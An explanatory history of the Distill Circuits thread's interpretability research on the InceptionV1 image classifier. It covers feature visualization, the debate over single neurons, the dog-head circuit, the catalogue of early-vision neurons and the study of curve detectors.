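# The Distill Circuits Thread on InceptionV1, 2020–2021

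## InceptionV1 and the argument about single neurons before 2020

The Circuits thread is a series of nine essays that a small group of researchers, most of them at the AI company OpenAI, published in the online journal Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. The essays study InceptionV1, an image classifier that a team led from Google built in 2014. Given a photograph, it returns a probability for each of 1,000 categories, such as "tabby cat" or "fireboat". Like other neural networks, it consists of simple units called neurons, connected by weights, which are numbers that set how strongly one neuron affects another. Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting them a little at a time until the network gives the right answers. This produces several million weights but no explanation of how they work. The group hoped to explain them by finding out what each neuron responds to, and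 then how the weights produce that response. Many researchers doubted that a single neuron responds to anything a person could name.

### Neurons, weights and the ReLU

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small window over this grid. At each position, it multiplies the numbers in the window by a fixed table of weights, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. Because the table is the same at every position, one that detects vertical edges can detect them anywhere in the picture. The thread's members called one such table, applied everywhere, a neuron, though engineers more often call it a channel.

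The last step is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive total unchanged. For example, for a 3×3-pixel window of a greyscale image, the weights might be +1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and −1 down the right, with a bias of −10.

| Brightness of left, middle and right columns | Weighted sum | After the bias | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
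| 9, 5, 1 | 27 − 3 = 24 | 14 | 14 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 15 − 15 = 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 1, 5, 9 | 3 − 27 = −24 | −34 | 0 |

The neuron "fires" only where the left side is bright and the right side is dark. The ReLU gives 0 for both the even patch and the reversed edge, which hides that the reversed edge was much further from firing. The thread's researchers therefore often plotted the value before the ReLU, as they did in the June 2020 essay *Curve Detectors*.

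From the second layer on, a neuron's inputs are the outputs of earlier neurons rather than colours. With a 5×5 window, 25 weights join one earlier neuron to one later neuron, one for each relative position, and a person can view them as a small picture. If the earlier neuron responds to wheels, positive weights along the bottom of the window make the later neuron fire more when wheels are underneath, and negative weights along the top make it fire less when wheels are overhead. In *Zoom In*, the thread's opening essay, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) built their whole programme on reading weights this way, which only works if somebody already knows what the earlier neuron responds to.

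### The network

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) described the network under the name GoogLeNet, a tribute to Yann LeCun's early network LeNet 5. GoogLeNet won the classification task in that year's ImageNet challenge, the main contest in image recognition, with a twelfth as many weights as the 2012 winner. The contest's training set holds 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Around a hundred of the categories are dog breeds, so many of InceptionV1's neurons respond to parts of dogs.

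The network begins with three plain convolutions, which the thread's members labelled conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2. Nine larger blocks follow: mixed3a and mixed3b, then mixed4a to mixed4e, then mixed5a and mixed5b. An averaging step and a final table of weights turn the output of mixed5b into 1,000 scores. Max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, repeatedly halve the grid. A 224×224 image becomes a 28×28 grid by mixed3a and a 7×7 grid by mixed5a. A neuron in mixed3b therefore gives 784 outputs per image, while a neuron in mixed5b gives only 49, each drawing on a much larger part of the picture. The notation "3b:379" means neuron 379 of layer mixed3b.

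Each of the nine blocks splits its computation into four parallel branches. One is a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the neurons at a single position. Two others apply a 1×1 convolution and then a larger one, 3×3 in one branch and 5×5 in the other. The fourth does max-pooling and then a 1×1 convolution. The block then joins the four sets of outputs into one layer. In mixed3b the branches contribute 128, 192, 96 and 64 neurons, 480 in all. Szegedy and colleagues used windows of several sizes so that the network could process an image at several scales at once.

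The 1×1 convolutions in front of the larger ones save computation. The 5×5 branch of mixed3b reads from 256 neurons and produces 96. A direct connection would need 25 × 256 × 96 weights, about 614,000. Reducing the 256 inputs to 32 intermediate channels first lowers that to about 85,000. This "bottleneck" makes the weights harder to read, because two tables of weights and a ReLU separate one layer from the next. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two tables together and treated the product as the connection, which, as they acknowledged, ignores the ReLU. Most of the thread's pictures of weights in the mixed layers rely on that approximation.

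The thread's members put the size of the network at around 10,000 neurons, which is a loose figure. The layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list add up to 5,808 neurons, or 7,280 with the bottleneck channels. The auxiliary classifiers, extra output branches that helped with training, may account for some of the difference. The first five layers, which the group catalogued first, hold 1,056 of the 5,808 neurons. On any of these counts, a few people could hope to work through the network by hand, which is partly why the group chose it.

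### Feature visualization and dataset examples

To find out what a neuron responds to, the group relied mainly on two methods that were older than the thread. One of them, feature visualization, generates an image that makes the neuron fire as strongly as possible. Erhan and colleagues introduced the core idea in 2009, but for years the results were mostly noise. The thread used the version from *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), a Distill essay whose appendix shows every channel of GoogLeNet.

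The procedure starts from an image of random noise. The researcher runs it through the network and measures how strongly the chosen neuron fires. Every operation in the network is differentiable for practical purposes, so the researcher can compute the gradient, which shows how much the neuron's output would rise if each pixel changed slightly. The researcher then changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the output, and repeats. The 2017 essay's images took 2,560 steps.

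On its own, this method produces fine-grained static that excites the neuron but doesn't resemble anything in a real photograph. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert suppressed the static by making small random changes to the image at each step. They shifted it by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5 per cent and rotated it by up to 5 degrees, so only patterns that still excited the neuron after these changes could build up. They also adjusted the image's spatial frequencies instead of its individual pixels, which slows the growth of fine-grained patterns.

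A single image can still mislead, because a neuron may respond to several things and the optimization will usually settle on one of them. To address this, researchers optimize several images together and add a diversity term, which penalizes resemblance between them. The 2017 essay measured resemblance with a method from work on artistic style. The method records how strongly each pair of channels in the layer fires together for each image, then compares these records across images.

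Dataset examples are simpler than optimized images. The researcher runs a large collection of photographs, usually ImageNet, through the network and keeps those that activate the neuron, ideally including weak and moderate activations as well as the strongest. These examples show how the neuron responds to real images, but they make it hard to tell which part of an image caused the response. A photograph of a dog may contain a snout, fur, a collar and a lawn, whereas everything in an optimized image is there because it raised the neuron's output.

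Neuron 4a:143 shows how the methods correct one another. The plain visualization had two eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes and one curved upward, which suggested fur texture instead. The dataset examples supported this second reading, and they included a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur. However, the diversity term can also add unrelated things to the images, such as stray eyes. Outside researchers did not test how well such images help people predict a neuron's behaviour until after 2020.

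Neuron 4e:55 was harder to interpret, because its visualizations showed cats, foxes and the bodies of cars, with no evident common idea. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network. Olah, later one of the thread's leading members, had thus published the main objection to it more than two years before it began.

### Whether the neurons meant anything

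In the textbook account of image networks, early layers find edges, middle layers combine edges into parts such as wheels and eyes, and late layers combine parts into objects. This account fits the idea that single neurons can be meaningful, and evidence for that idea accumulated through the 2010s. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a network only to tell kinds of scene apart and found that some of its neurons had learned to detect objects without being given object labels. Outside vision, Radford and colleagues (2017) reported a neuron that tracked the sentiment of product reviews.

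Most of this evidence depended on a person looking at images and naming what they had in common, and people readily find patterns, whether or not they are there. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the naming. They merged several existing collections into one data set, Broden, in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each neuron they set a threshold that its output exceeds only 0.5 per cent of the time, and marked the regions of each image where the output passed it. They then compared these regions with those that people had labelled with each concept, such as "cat" or "wheel". The score was the intersection over union, which is the area that the two sets of regions share divided by the total area they cover. They named each neuron after its best-scoring concept, provided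 the score passed 0.04.

That threshold is low enough that a neuron can meet it while matching its concept rather badly. However, Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds left the ranking of networks unchanged. They also asked paid raters whether the labels fitted. At the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of labels written by people. At the first layer the figures were 37 and 82 per cent, partly because Broden has few labels for what neurons respond to there. A neuron that responds to something absent from Broden gets a wrong label or none, which matters for a network with many oddly specific detectors.

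In 2013 Szegedy, who also led the work on GoogLeNet, and his co-authors reported that random mixtures of neurons were as interpretable as the neurons themselves. This would mean that a neuron that seems to detect wheels is no more meaningful than a random mixture. Bau and colleagues ran the most direct test. They replaced the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures, using a rotation that loses no information and that a later layer could undo exactly. The number of distinct concepts with a matching detector fell by 80 per cent. The readable neurons were therefore not an artefact of generous labelling, because the same labelling gave far fewer detectors after the rotation. *Feature Visualization* reported an intermediate result, in which random mixtures often looked meaningful, but less often than single neurons did. GoogLeNet had more concept detectors than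 AlexNet and fewer than two other standard designs, VGG and ResNet.

A neuron can be easy to interpret without being important to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) by ablation, fixing one neuron's output at zero and measuring how much worse the network became. They compared the damage with the neuron's class selectivity. This is its average output for the category it responds to most, minus its average for all the others, divided by the sum of the two, so a neuron that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else scores 0.5. Highly selective neurons were no more important than the rest, and in networks trained on the small image set CIFAR-10, selectivity and importance had a correlation of −0.428. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods based on finding the best input for a single neuron,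 including feature visualization, "may be misleading".

Class selectivity is a narrow measure of what a neuron detects. A perfect curve detector would score close to zero, because clocks, cups and car tyres all have curves. Morcos and colleagues noted that they had not measured selectivity for features, and that their result might not apply to it. Their work agrees with Network Dissection about batch normalization, a training technique that rescales each layer's outputs. Morcos and colleagues found that it made individual neurons less selective, and Network Dissection found that it made them less interpretable. InceptionV1 predates the technique, so its neurons may have been easier to interpret than those of many later networks.

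The best-known sceptical result came from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used an algorithm that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and showed these to people and to four networks, including GoogLeNet. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time and GoogLeNet 31.2 per cent. Geirhos and colleagues also reported on networks by Brendel and Bethge that can combine information only within small patches. With patches of 9×9 pixels, such a network still had the right category among its five best guesses for 70.0 per cent of ImageNet images, against 92.9 per cent for a standard ResNet-50. Many ImageNet images, it seems, can be classified without using an object's overall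 shape.

These experiments measure the network's final answer, whereas the dispute over neurons is about its hidden layers. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that networks mostly classified images by texture even when shape information could be decoded from their hidden layers. A network can thus contain shape detectors and still label the cat with elephant skin as an elephant. The bias depended much more on how researchers altered the training images than on the network's design.

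Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) have since challenged the texture result in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They objected that the repainted images spread texture over the background as well as the object, and that the human volunteers answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. They instead removed one cue at a time. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed texture away, but only 28 per cent when they cut the image into a 6×6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. By their own measure, the smoothing left about half of the texture, so the 80 per cent somewhat overstates how well the network does without it. The drop under shuffling is harder to dismiss, and heavy reliance on local shape is about what one would expect of a network built from detectors for curves, eyes and wheels.

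In 2020, Olah and colleagues found the belief that networks understand nothing beyond texture to be quite common. They thought part of the trouble was that people lacked clear vocabulary for distinguishing an object detector from a detector for a texture that happens to go with the object. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of tutorial slides, gave neuron 4b:409 as an example. Its dataset examples are dogs' heads, but a snout detector would pick out the same photographs, and so would a detector for a kind of fur that grows only on the head. The feature visualization contained a snout, eyes and fur in a head-like arrangement, which favours the dog-head interpretation, at least for the strongest responses. Olah remarked that machine learning had no tradition of evaluating such claims, and suggested learning from neuroscientists, who had spent decades presenting controlled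 stimuli to single cells and recording what made them fire.

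## Three claims and a first catalogue, March to April 2020

### A thread of short articles

An article about one neuron, or about the weights connecting a dozen of them, is much smaller than a normal machine-learning paper. Distill, which Olah had helped to found, published such articles in what its editors called a thread, a web page to which researchers would add short pieces over time, interspersed with critical commentary from experts in neighbouring fields. Anyone could join in through an open Slack channel. Authors already in the thread decided which new articles to include, and an editor not involved in the work would settle any disagreements. The editors thought the format might turn out to be great or terrible, and planned to try it twice before judging it.

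According to Olah's 2020 tutorial slides, the Slack channel had more than 300 members. About 20 of them took an active part, and about ten researchers at several institutions had circuits projects under way. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh et al., 2021) reports more than 600 members by January 2021. Few members became authors. The citation for the whole thread has nine names, six of which are on its first essay, and the thread's page lists no outside commentary.

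In July 2021, Distill's volunteer editors, who were burnt out, announced in *Distill Hiatus* (2021) that the journal would pause for at least a year, though existing threads could still grow. They had come to think that most authors would do better to publish on their own websites, and that the real shortage was of people with the time and the mix of scientific and design skills needed for Distill-style articles.

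### Features, circuits and universality

*Zoom In*, published on 10 March 2020, makes three claims about neural networks. Olah and colleagues called the claims deliberately speculative and meant them partly as statements of fact and partly as advice on how to study networks.

The claim about features is that they are the basic units of a network and that each one corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. If three neurons output 2, 0 and 5, and a direction gives them weights of 0.5, 0 and 1, the feature has the value 0.5 × 2 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 5 = 6. A single neuron is the direction with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on the others. The group mostly worked with single neurons, because thousands of hours of looking at them had convinced its members that the typical neuron is understandable, even if it seems mysterious at first.

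This claim is hard to refute because it refers to directions. Some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. The essay describes these neurons as a major obstacle, but they do not contradict the claim, because the real features might lie along other directions in the same layer. A sceptic would have to show that no set of directions makes sense, which is far harder than finding one neuron that doesn't.

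The claim about circuits is that weights connect features into circuits, which can also be studied rigorously. A circuit is a set of features, often fewer than a dozen, together with the weights between them. The connection between two neurons is a single entry in the table of weights. If the features are directions, meaning combinations of neurons, the connection is n₁Wn₂ᵀ, where W is the table of weights between the layers, and n₁ and n₂ list how much each neuron counts towards each feature. Suppose two earlier neurons connect to a later one with weights of 0.8 and 0.1. A feature made of half of each earlier neuron then connects to the later one with a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. Olah and his co-authors had expected the weights to be a mess but found orderly patterns, often with some symmetry.

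The last claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. Olah and colleagues called their evidence for it "anecdotal". They had seen two kinds of low-level feature, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, in four networks of different design: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet. They had also seen some of these features in networks trained to recognise places rather than objects. They had not compared the weights that produce the features, so they had no similar evidence for universal circuits.

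"Zoom In" explained why earlier evidence did not settle whether different networks learn the same features. Other researchers had found neurons in different networks with highly correlated outputs. But a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies would also be correlated, even though they are different features. A proper test would first establish what a feature is in one network, then find the same feature in others, and then check that the same pattern of weights produces it each time.

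Much of the research plan depends on whether universality holds. If it does, a catalogue made from one network is useful for all of them. If it doesn't, researchers would have to choose a few important networks to study and hope that engineers did not replace them every year. Olah and colleagues thought that circuits research could survive the failure of universality, but not the failure of the other two claims. A year later, Olah was much more confident in universality. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that networks with different designs and training data form the same features and even the same circuits.

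The precedent for stating such claims before the evidence was in came from biology. In 1839 the physiologist Theodor Schwann claimed that the cell is the unit of structure and organisation in living things, that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of the organism, and that cells form freely out of the surrounding material, much as crystals do. Biologists still accept the first two claims. The third was wrong, and in the 1850s Robert Remak and Rudolf Virchow argued that cells come only from other cells. Schwann's error did little lasting harm because he had stated the claim clearly enough for others to find the mistake. Olah and colleagues wanted their own claims to be useful in the same way, even if one of them turned out to be wrong.

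### Interpretability as a natural science

Researchers had no agreed way to test whether the claims were right. Olah and colleagues compared interpretability to the fields that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called pre-paradigmatic, whose members do not yet agree on what to study, how to study it, or how to judge the results. Researchers from deep learning tended to want a standard benchmark for scoring interpretability methods, while those from human-computer interaction preferred experiments with users. Both approaches measure whether a method is useful without directly testing whether researchers' conclusions about a network are true.

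*Zoom In* proposes studying a neural network as biologists study an organism, and making claims about it that experiments could disprove. Such claims are easier to make about a small circuit than about a whole network, which is too complicated for many interesting statements about it to be both precise and true. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights, and if the prediction fails, they misunderstood the circuit. For a very small circuit, whether a claim is true becomes a mathematical question.

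A true statement about twelve neurons, however, explains very little of what the network does. Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, people could break statements about a whole network down into statements about circuits. In the 2021 interview, Olah estimated that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 weights, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He was still optimistic, partly because recurring patterns can greatly simplify the work.

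The essay also answers an expected objection, that looking at pictures was too qualitative to be science. It says that microscopes languished for around fifty years before Robert Hooke published *Micrographia* in 1665. Hooke's book of drawings, which included the first picture of a cell, changed biology even though it contained no theory of cells and no measurements that mattered much to later biologists.

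Hooke is a fair precedent, but his case is also a warning. The cells he drew in a slice of cork were the empty walls of plant cells, and he did not think they were alive. His drawing was accurate, and other people could look for themselves, but for a long time nobody knew what the cells were for. Somebody who names a neuron after looking at pictures can likewise misinterpret accurate pictures. The seven kinds of evidence the essay lists for curve detectors, from controlled stimuli to weights set by hand, are an attempt to go beyond pictures.

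In April 2020 the group released OpenAI Microscope, a public website with pictures of every significant layer and neuron in eight well-known vision networks. According to InfoQ (2020), the site included feature visualizations, the photographs that make each neuron fire strongly, and plots of its response to artificial images. The underlying software was already free, but OpenAI called visualizing neurons with it tedious, and rendering whole networks could take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor. Microscope cut the time needed to look up a neuron from minutes to seconds, which the team said helped them discover high-low frequency detectors.

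Every neuron on OpenAI Microscope has its own link. OpenAI's announcement gave the example of a researcher speculating that 4c:447 detects cars by combining a wheel detector, 4b:373, with a window detector, 4b:237. Anyone who doubts this can open the three pages and check. The links also make clear which network a person is discussing, which was a problem when five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation. Microscope therefore protects well against researchers who show only the convenient neurons, but less well against a misleading method, because a doubter sees the same kinds of picture as the person who made the claim.

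### The dog-head circuit

Few people doubted that a network could detect shapes as simple as curves. To show that circuits also exist for complicated things, Olah and colleagues described how InceptionV1 detects dog heads, whichever way they face. Their diagram shows fourteen neurons across four layers, with two in mixed3b, four in mixed4a, six in mixed4b and two in mixed4c.

For three layers, the circuit consists of two mirrored pathways, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads. Positive weights connect neurons within each pathway, and negative weights connect the two pathways, so evidence for a left-facing head suppresses the right-facing detectors and vice versa. The pathways then merge in neurons that fire for heads facing either direction.

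The weights also depend on position, since each connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights. In mixed4b, neurons 4b:443 and 4b:429 respond to a head with a neck attached, and each takes input from head detectors in mixed4a. Those weights are positive only on the side where the head should be, so a head at the wrong end of the neck does not excite the neuron. In the neurons that combine the two directions, the positive weights extend from the centre towards one side for left-facing heads and towards the other for right-facing ones, so the snouts in both cases converge on the same point.

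Olah and his co-authors named this pattern, in which the network detects each case separately and then accepts either, "unioning over cases". They added that the mutual suppression makes the circuit behave a little like an XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The reason can be seen in a simplified version where each pathway subtracts the other's evidence from its own and applies the ReLU, and the final neuron adds the two results.

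| Evidence for left, right | Left pathway | Right pathway | Final neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1, 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows strong evidence for both directions at once, as a jumble of eyes, fur and snouts might produce, and the final neuron does not fire. The real network behaves less cleanly because the suppression is only partial. A cruder network could have skipped the pathways and detected any such jumble. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced something more selective.

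It is less clear how much of the detection goes through the two pathways. A note in the essay mentions more direct routes by which parts of a head affect the later detectors, but gives no figure for how much each route contributes. According to the essay, a later article would test the account by editing the weights, but none of the thread's remaining essays returned to the circuit. The closest thing to a test is in Olah's slides, where he reports that removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector made the network misclassify animals that face right. The natural-science argument requires this sort of prediction. The result supports the split between left and right, though the slides do not count the errors or show what happened to animals facing left.

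Five years later, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) reported a similar arrangement in the same layers. Bozoukov used a second network, trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a longer list of features, to look for features spread over several neurons. One feature in mixed4b responded to animals facing left and another to animals facing right, and both fed a single feature in mixed4c. To trace the links, Bozoukov deleted the activity most closely related to a feature in one layer and looked for the largest change in the next. This is a single example, and the labels come from looking at images. One passage describes the mixed4c feature as a detector of animal faces, and another describes it as a detector of animals near the bottom of the picture. Still, it is a second sign, from a different method, that InceptionV1 detects left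 and right separately before merging them.

### The catalogue of early vision

In April 2020 the group turned from one circuit to whole layers. They sorted all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into families. Neurons in a family detect variations of the same thing, such as one shape at different angles. The project began because Olah wanted to think at least briefly about every neuron in InceptionV1.

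To classify a neuron, the researchers looked at its feature visualization and dataset examples, then at the earlier neurons that feed it and the later neurons that use it. These connections are useful evidence because they do not depend on the neuron's own images. However, interpreting them requires understanding the connected neurons, so one wrong label can make other wrong labels look right.

| Layer | Neurons | What the layer adds |
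|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Edges and colour contrasts |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Edges in less exact positions, with either side dark |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines, tiny curves, corners |
| mixed3a | 256 | Larger curves, small circles and eyes, triangles, absence of colour |
| mixed3b | 480 | Object boundaries, spirals, parted fur, small heads |

The features in InceptionV1's first layer are familiar to specialists. *Distill: Early Vision in CNNs*, an article in the machine-learning newsletter Dynamically Typed, put 85 per cent of the layer's neurons in two groups, line detectors and colour-contrast detectors. The line detectors are Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or stripe at one angle and appear in the first layer of practically every vision network. InceptionV1's Gabor filters are messier than most. The Circuits team suspected that the training signal had barely reached this layer, because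 Google's engineers built the network before the techniques that later made deep networks easier to train.

Gabor filters usually come in pairs, each the negative of the other, and the next layer combines them. The edge detector in the earlier worked example output 14 when the left side was bright and 0 when the right side was. Its negative does the reverse. A neuron in conv2d1 that adds their outputs gives 14 for either edge and 0 for an even patch, so it detects an edge regardless of which side is dark. Neuroscientists call cells in the brain's visual system that behave this way complex cells. The dog-head circuit similarly detects a head whether it faces left or right.

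Neurons in conv2d2 combine short edge segments into simple shapes. About a quarter prefer one long line, others detect tiny curves or corners, and one detects a very small circle. All of them still fire moderately for an incomplete version of their shape, such as a small curve running alongside the line that a line detector prefers.

The neatest circuit in the catalogue is a black-and-white detector in mixed3a. Earlier colour neurons compare roughly opposite colours, such as blue and yellow, but this one responds to the absence of colour. Nearly all its large weights are negative connections from colour detectors. For illustration, suppose the neuron has a bias of +10 and a weight of −4 from each colour detector. On a grey patch the colour detectors all output 0, and the neuron outputs 10. If any one detector outputs 3, the total is 10 − 12 = −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. The neuron therefore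 computes NOT (red OR blue OR any other colour). The group guessed that this helps the network recognise greyscale photographs, which may be more common in some ImageNet categories than in others. A later neuron does respond to black-and-white portraits.

The same layer has triangle detectors, which the network builds from lines. Their pictures alone suggest that they only detect triangles, but later layers often use them as general detectors of several edges at once, or as one of many clues to the outline of a bulging object. Tracing where a neuron's output goes can therefore change the understanding of what the neuron does.

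By mixed3b, neurons are harder to describe, though some are still easy. Boundary detectors, which look at first like edge detectors, combine several signs that one object ends and another begins, including changes of colour and changes from fine to coarse texture. They respond mostly regardless of which side is which. Oriented fur detectors respond where fur parts, like hair on a head, by combining simpler fur detectors whose directions converge. Dynamically Typed counted more than a dozen categories in this layer, but many neurons fitted none of them neatly. Some seemed to be an intermediate step toward detecting a part of an animal, while still responding to much else.

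The group also compared its labels with automatic labels from Network Dissection. In mixed3b the automatic labels often named whole objects, which a layer so near the input is unlikely to detect. For example, neuron 3b:372 best matched "cat", but the group thought it looked like a detector for whiskers pointing left. This favours human labelling, but the comparison was not impartial, because the people who judged the labels had written one set of them.

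The group called its families of neurons ad hoc. It suspected that some were real groupings, but described others as categories of convenience or said it had little confidence in them. It planned whole articles on a few neurons, but had spent only a few minutes on many others. In his slides, Olah put coverage of these early layers at about 80 per cent, and said the group understood about 3,000 of the network's 10,000 neurons well. So that readers could check for cherry-picking, the catalogue let them click on any neuron and see the 50 neurons most strongly connected to it in the layer before and the 50 in the layer after. The group also released the full classification as data files.

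"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" sorts neurons into families without yet having a theory to explain them, and cites Dmitri Mendeleev as a precedent. Mendeleev supposedly arrived at the periodic table by writing the elements on cards and rearranging them, though the paper notes that some historians doubt the story of the cards. Biologists, too, classified species long before the theory of evolution explained the groups. The paper leaves open whether there is "in some sense" a periodic table of low-level visual features, and whether its families reflect real clusters or only an arrangement that people find helpful.

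## Curve detectors and the tests of what they respond to, June 2020

The group spent months on ten of the neurons in its catalogue, all in mixed3b, and published the results in June 2020. These neurons respond to curved lines and edges, each most strongly to curves at its own orientation. The group had expected the work to take a week and worried that ten neurons were too narrow a subject for an article.

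Curves were a good way to settle the argument about single neurons because they are only a little more complicated than edges, which nearly everyone accepted that networks detect. Curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons are close enough to the input that a person can trace every connection back to the pixels. It was still surprising to find neurons that detect curves, because nothing in the network's training directly rewarded them for it.

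A typical curve detector responds most strongly to a curve with a radius of around 60 pixels. Its output falls gradually as the curve rotates away from the neuron's preferred orientation, while brightness, colour and texture make little difference. It does not activate at about nine in ten positions. The network builds it mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. The group did not count neurons that use curves to detect something larger, such as a circle or a spiral, as curve detectors.

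### Four claims and seven arguments

It is fairly easy to show that when one of these neurons fires strongly, the picture contains a curve. The group wanted to establish four claims that are more contentious. Causality means that the curve itself makes the neuron fire, rather than something that often accompanies curves, such as a clock face. Generality means that the neuron responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. Purity means that it has no meaningful second function, and that its weak responses to edges and angles are by-products of how it detects curves. The family claim is that the neurons together cover every orientation.

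Purity is the hardest of the four claims to establish, because it requires ruling out everything else that might make the neuron fire. No single experiment covers them all, and Olah and colleagues had listed seven kinds of evidence in *Zoom In*.

| Argument | Procedure | Result for curve detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Optimize an image to make the neuron fire | The image reliably contains curves |
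| Dataset examples | Collect photographs that make the neuron fire strongly or moderately | Strong responses go with good curves, moderate ones with flawed or tilted curves |
| Synthetic examples | Draw images with controlled properties | The neuron fires only near its own orientation, and not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners |
| Joint tuning | Rotate photographs that make one neuron fire | As that neuron falls silent, its neighbour starts to fire |
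| Feature implementation | Read the weights that feed the neuron | The large weights form a method for detecting curves, though many small ones remain unexplained |
| Feature use | Look at the later neurons that use the output | They detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature |
| Handwritten circuit | Set the weights by hand, following the explanation | The artificial neurons behave much like the originals |

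None of the seven arguments is specific to curves. Olah and colleagues thought that all of them would work, with some changes, for neurons that detect a boundary between coarse and fine texture. For a dog-head detector, a researcher could use a 3D model to make synthetic heads at different angles, although such tests take much more effort for complicated features. Dataset examples, synthetic examples and tuning curves are long-standing methods in visual neuroscience, and Olah and colleagues defended their evidence on the grounds that it seemed to meet that field's standards. However, the list does not specify how much of each kind of evidence is enough, so a researcher still has to judge that.

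The first four arguments depend only on behaviour, meaning how strongly the neuron fires for a given input. The last three depend on the weights, and the group left most of that work to a later article.

### What the optimized images contain

Feature visualization produced curves for all ten neurons, even when the group added the diversity term. If a curve detector responded about equally to two unrelated things, as 4e:55 does, the diversity term would probably have revealed both. Feature visualization also supports the causality claim, because the optimization adds only what raises the neuron's output.

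An optimized image is a far more extreme stimulus than almost any photograph, so it gives little information about weak responses. A neuron could respond most strongly to curves and weakly to something quite different, yet its optimized images might contain only curves.

In the images, the two sides of the curve had bright, opposite colours, because the detectors respond more strongly when the colour changes at the boundary. Small lines also stuck out at right angles to the curve on both sides, like the teeth of a comb, an effect the group named combing. It appeared in curve detectors from many networks, including some trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. The group also found weak evidence of combing in a macaque. Neuroscientists had run a similar optimization on a neuron in V4, a visual area of the brain, and one of the strongest stimuli was a circle with lines projecting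 from it.

The group gave several explanations for combing without favouring one. Everyday round objects often have lines that meet their edge at right angles, as a wheel does with its spokes and a clock face with its minute marks. Combing might also help later neurons detect fur, or perpendicular lines might provide more contrast with the curve than a plain background does.

The most interesting suggestion was that combing is a side effect of a shortcut in the network. A curve detector has to distinguish one strong line from a texture of many parallel lines, so extra parallel lines should lower its output, but only up to a point. Suppose a detector for perpendicular lines adds 20 to the curve neuron's total, and parallel lines suppress that line detector. Because of the ReLU, the line detector's output cannot go below zero, so the parallel lines can never lower the curve neuron's total by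 more than 20. This connection would limit the reduction without any dedicated neurons, and it would also make the curve neuron respond to perpendicular lines. The group found combing in line detectors too, which fits an explanation based on how the network builds shapes better than one based on clocks and wheels. It did not test any of these explanations.

### How 3b:379 responds to photographs

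For the more laborious experiments, the group concentrated on one of the ten neurons, 3b:379. Its average value before the ReLU, over patches of ImageNet photographs, is about −200, well below the zero it must exceed to fire. It fires for about 11 per cent of patches. Above zero, the distribution has an exponential tail, in which the number of patches falls by roughly the same factor with each equal increase in activation, so strong responses are very rare.

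The group sampled patches at random from every part of this distribution and arranged them by activation. The patches with the highest values contained curves like the one in the feature visualization. Those with weakly positive values contained curves that were too flat or slightly tilted. Patches near zero mostly contained straight lines or no arcs, though some had curves about 45 degrees off the neuron's orientation. The most negative values came from curves tilted further. The neuron's activation thus falls as the patch departs from its ideal curve, and a curve tilted far enough suppresses it more than the absence of a curve.

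Many of the photographs that most strongly excited 3b:379 showed clocks. To find out whether it was a clock detector, the group used attribution, which calculates how much each earlier neuron contributes to a neuron's total input by multiplying the earlier neuron's output by the weight. For example, a line detector that outputs 30 through a weight of +2 contributes 60, and a texture detector that outputs 10 through a weight of −1 contributes −10. The group then optimized an image to excite the earlier neurons in proportion to the size of their contributions, ignoring the sign so that the image would also show what inhibited the neuron. The resulting images were transparent grey drawings that could be laid over the photographs, and they showed that the curves in the photographs made the neuron fire.

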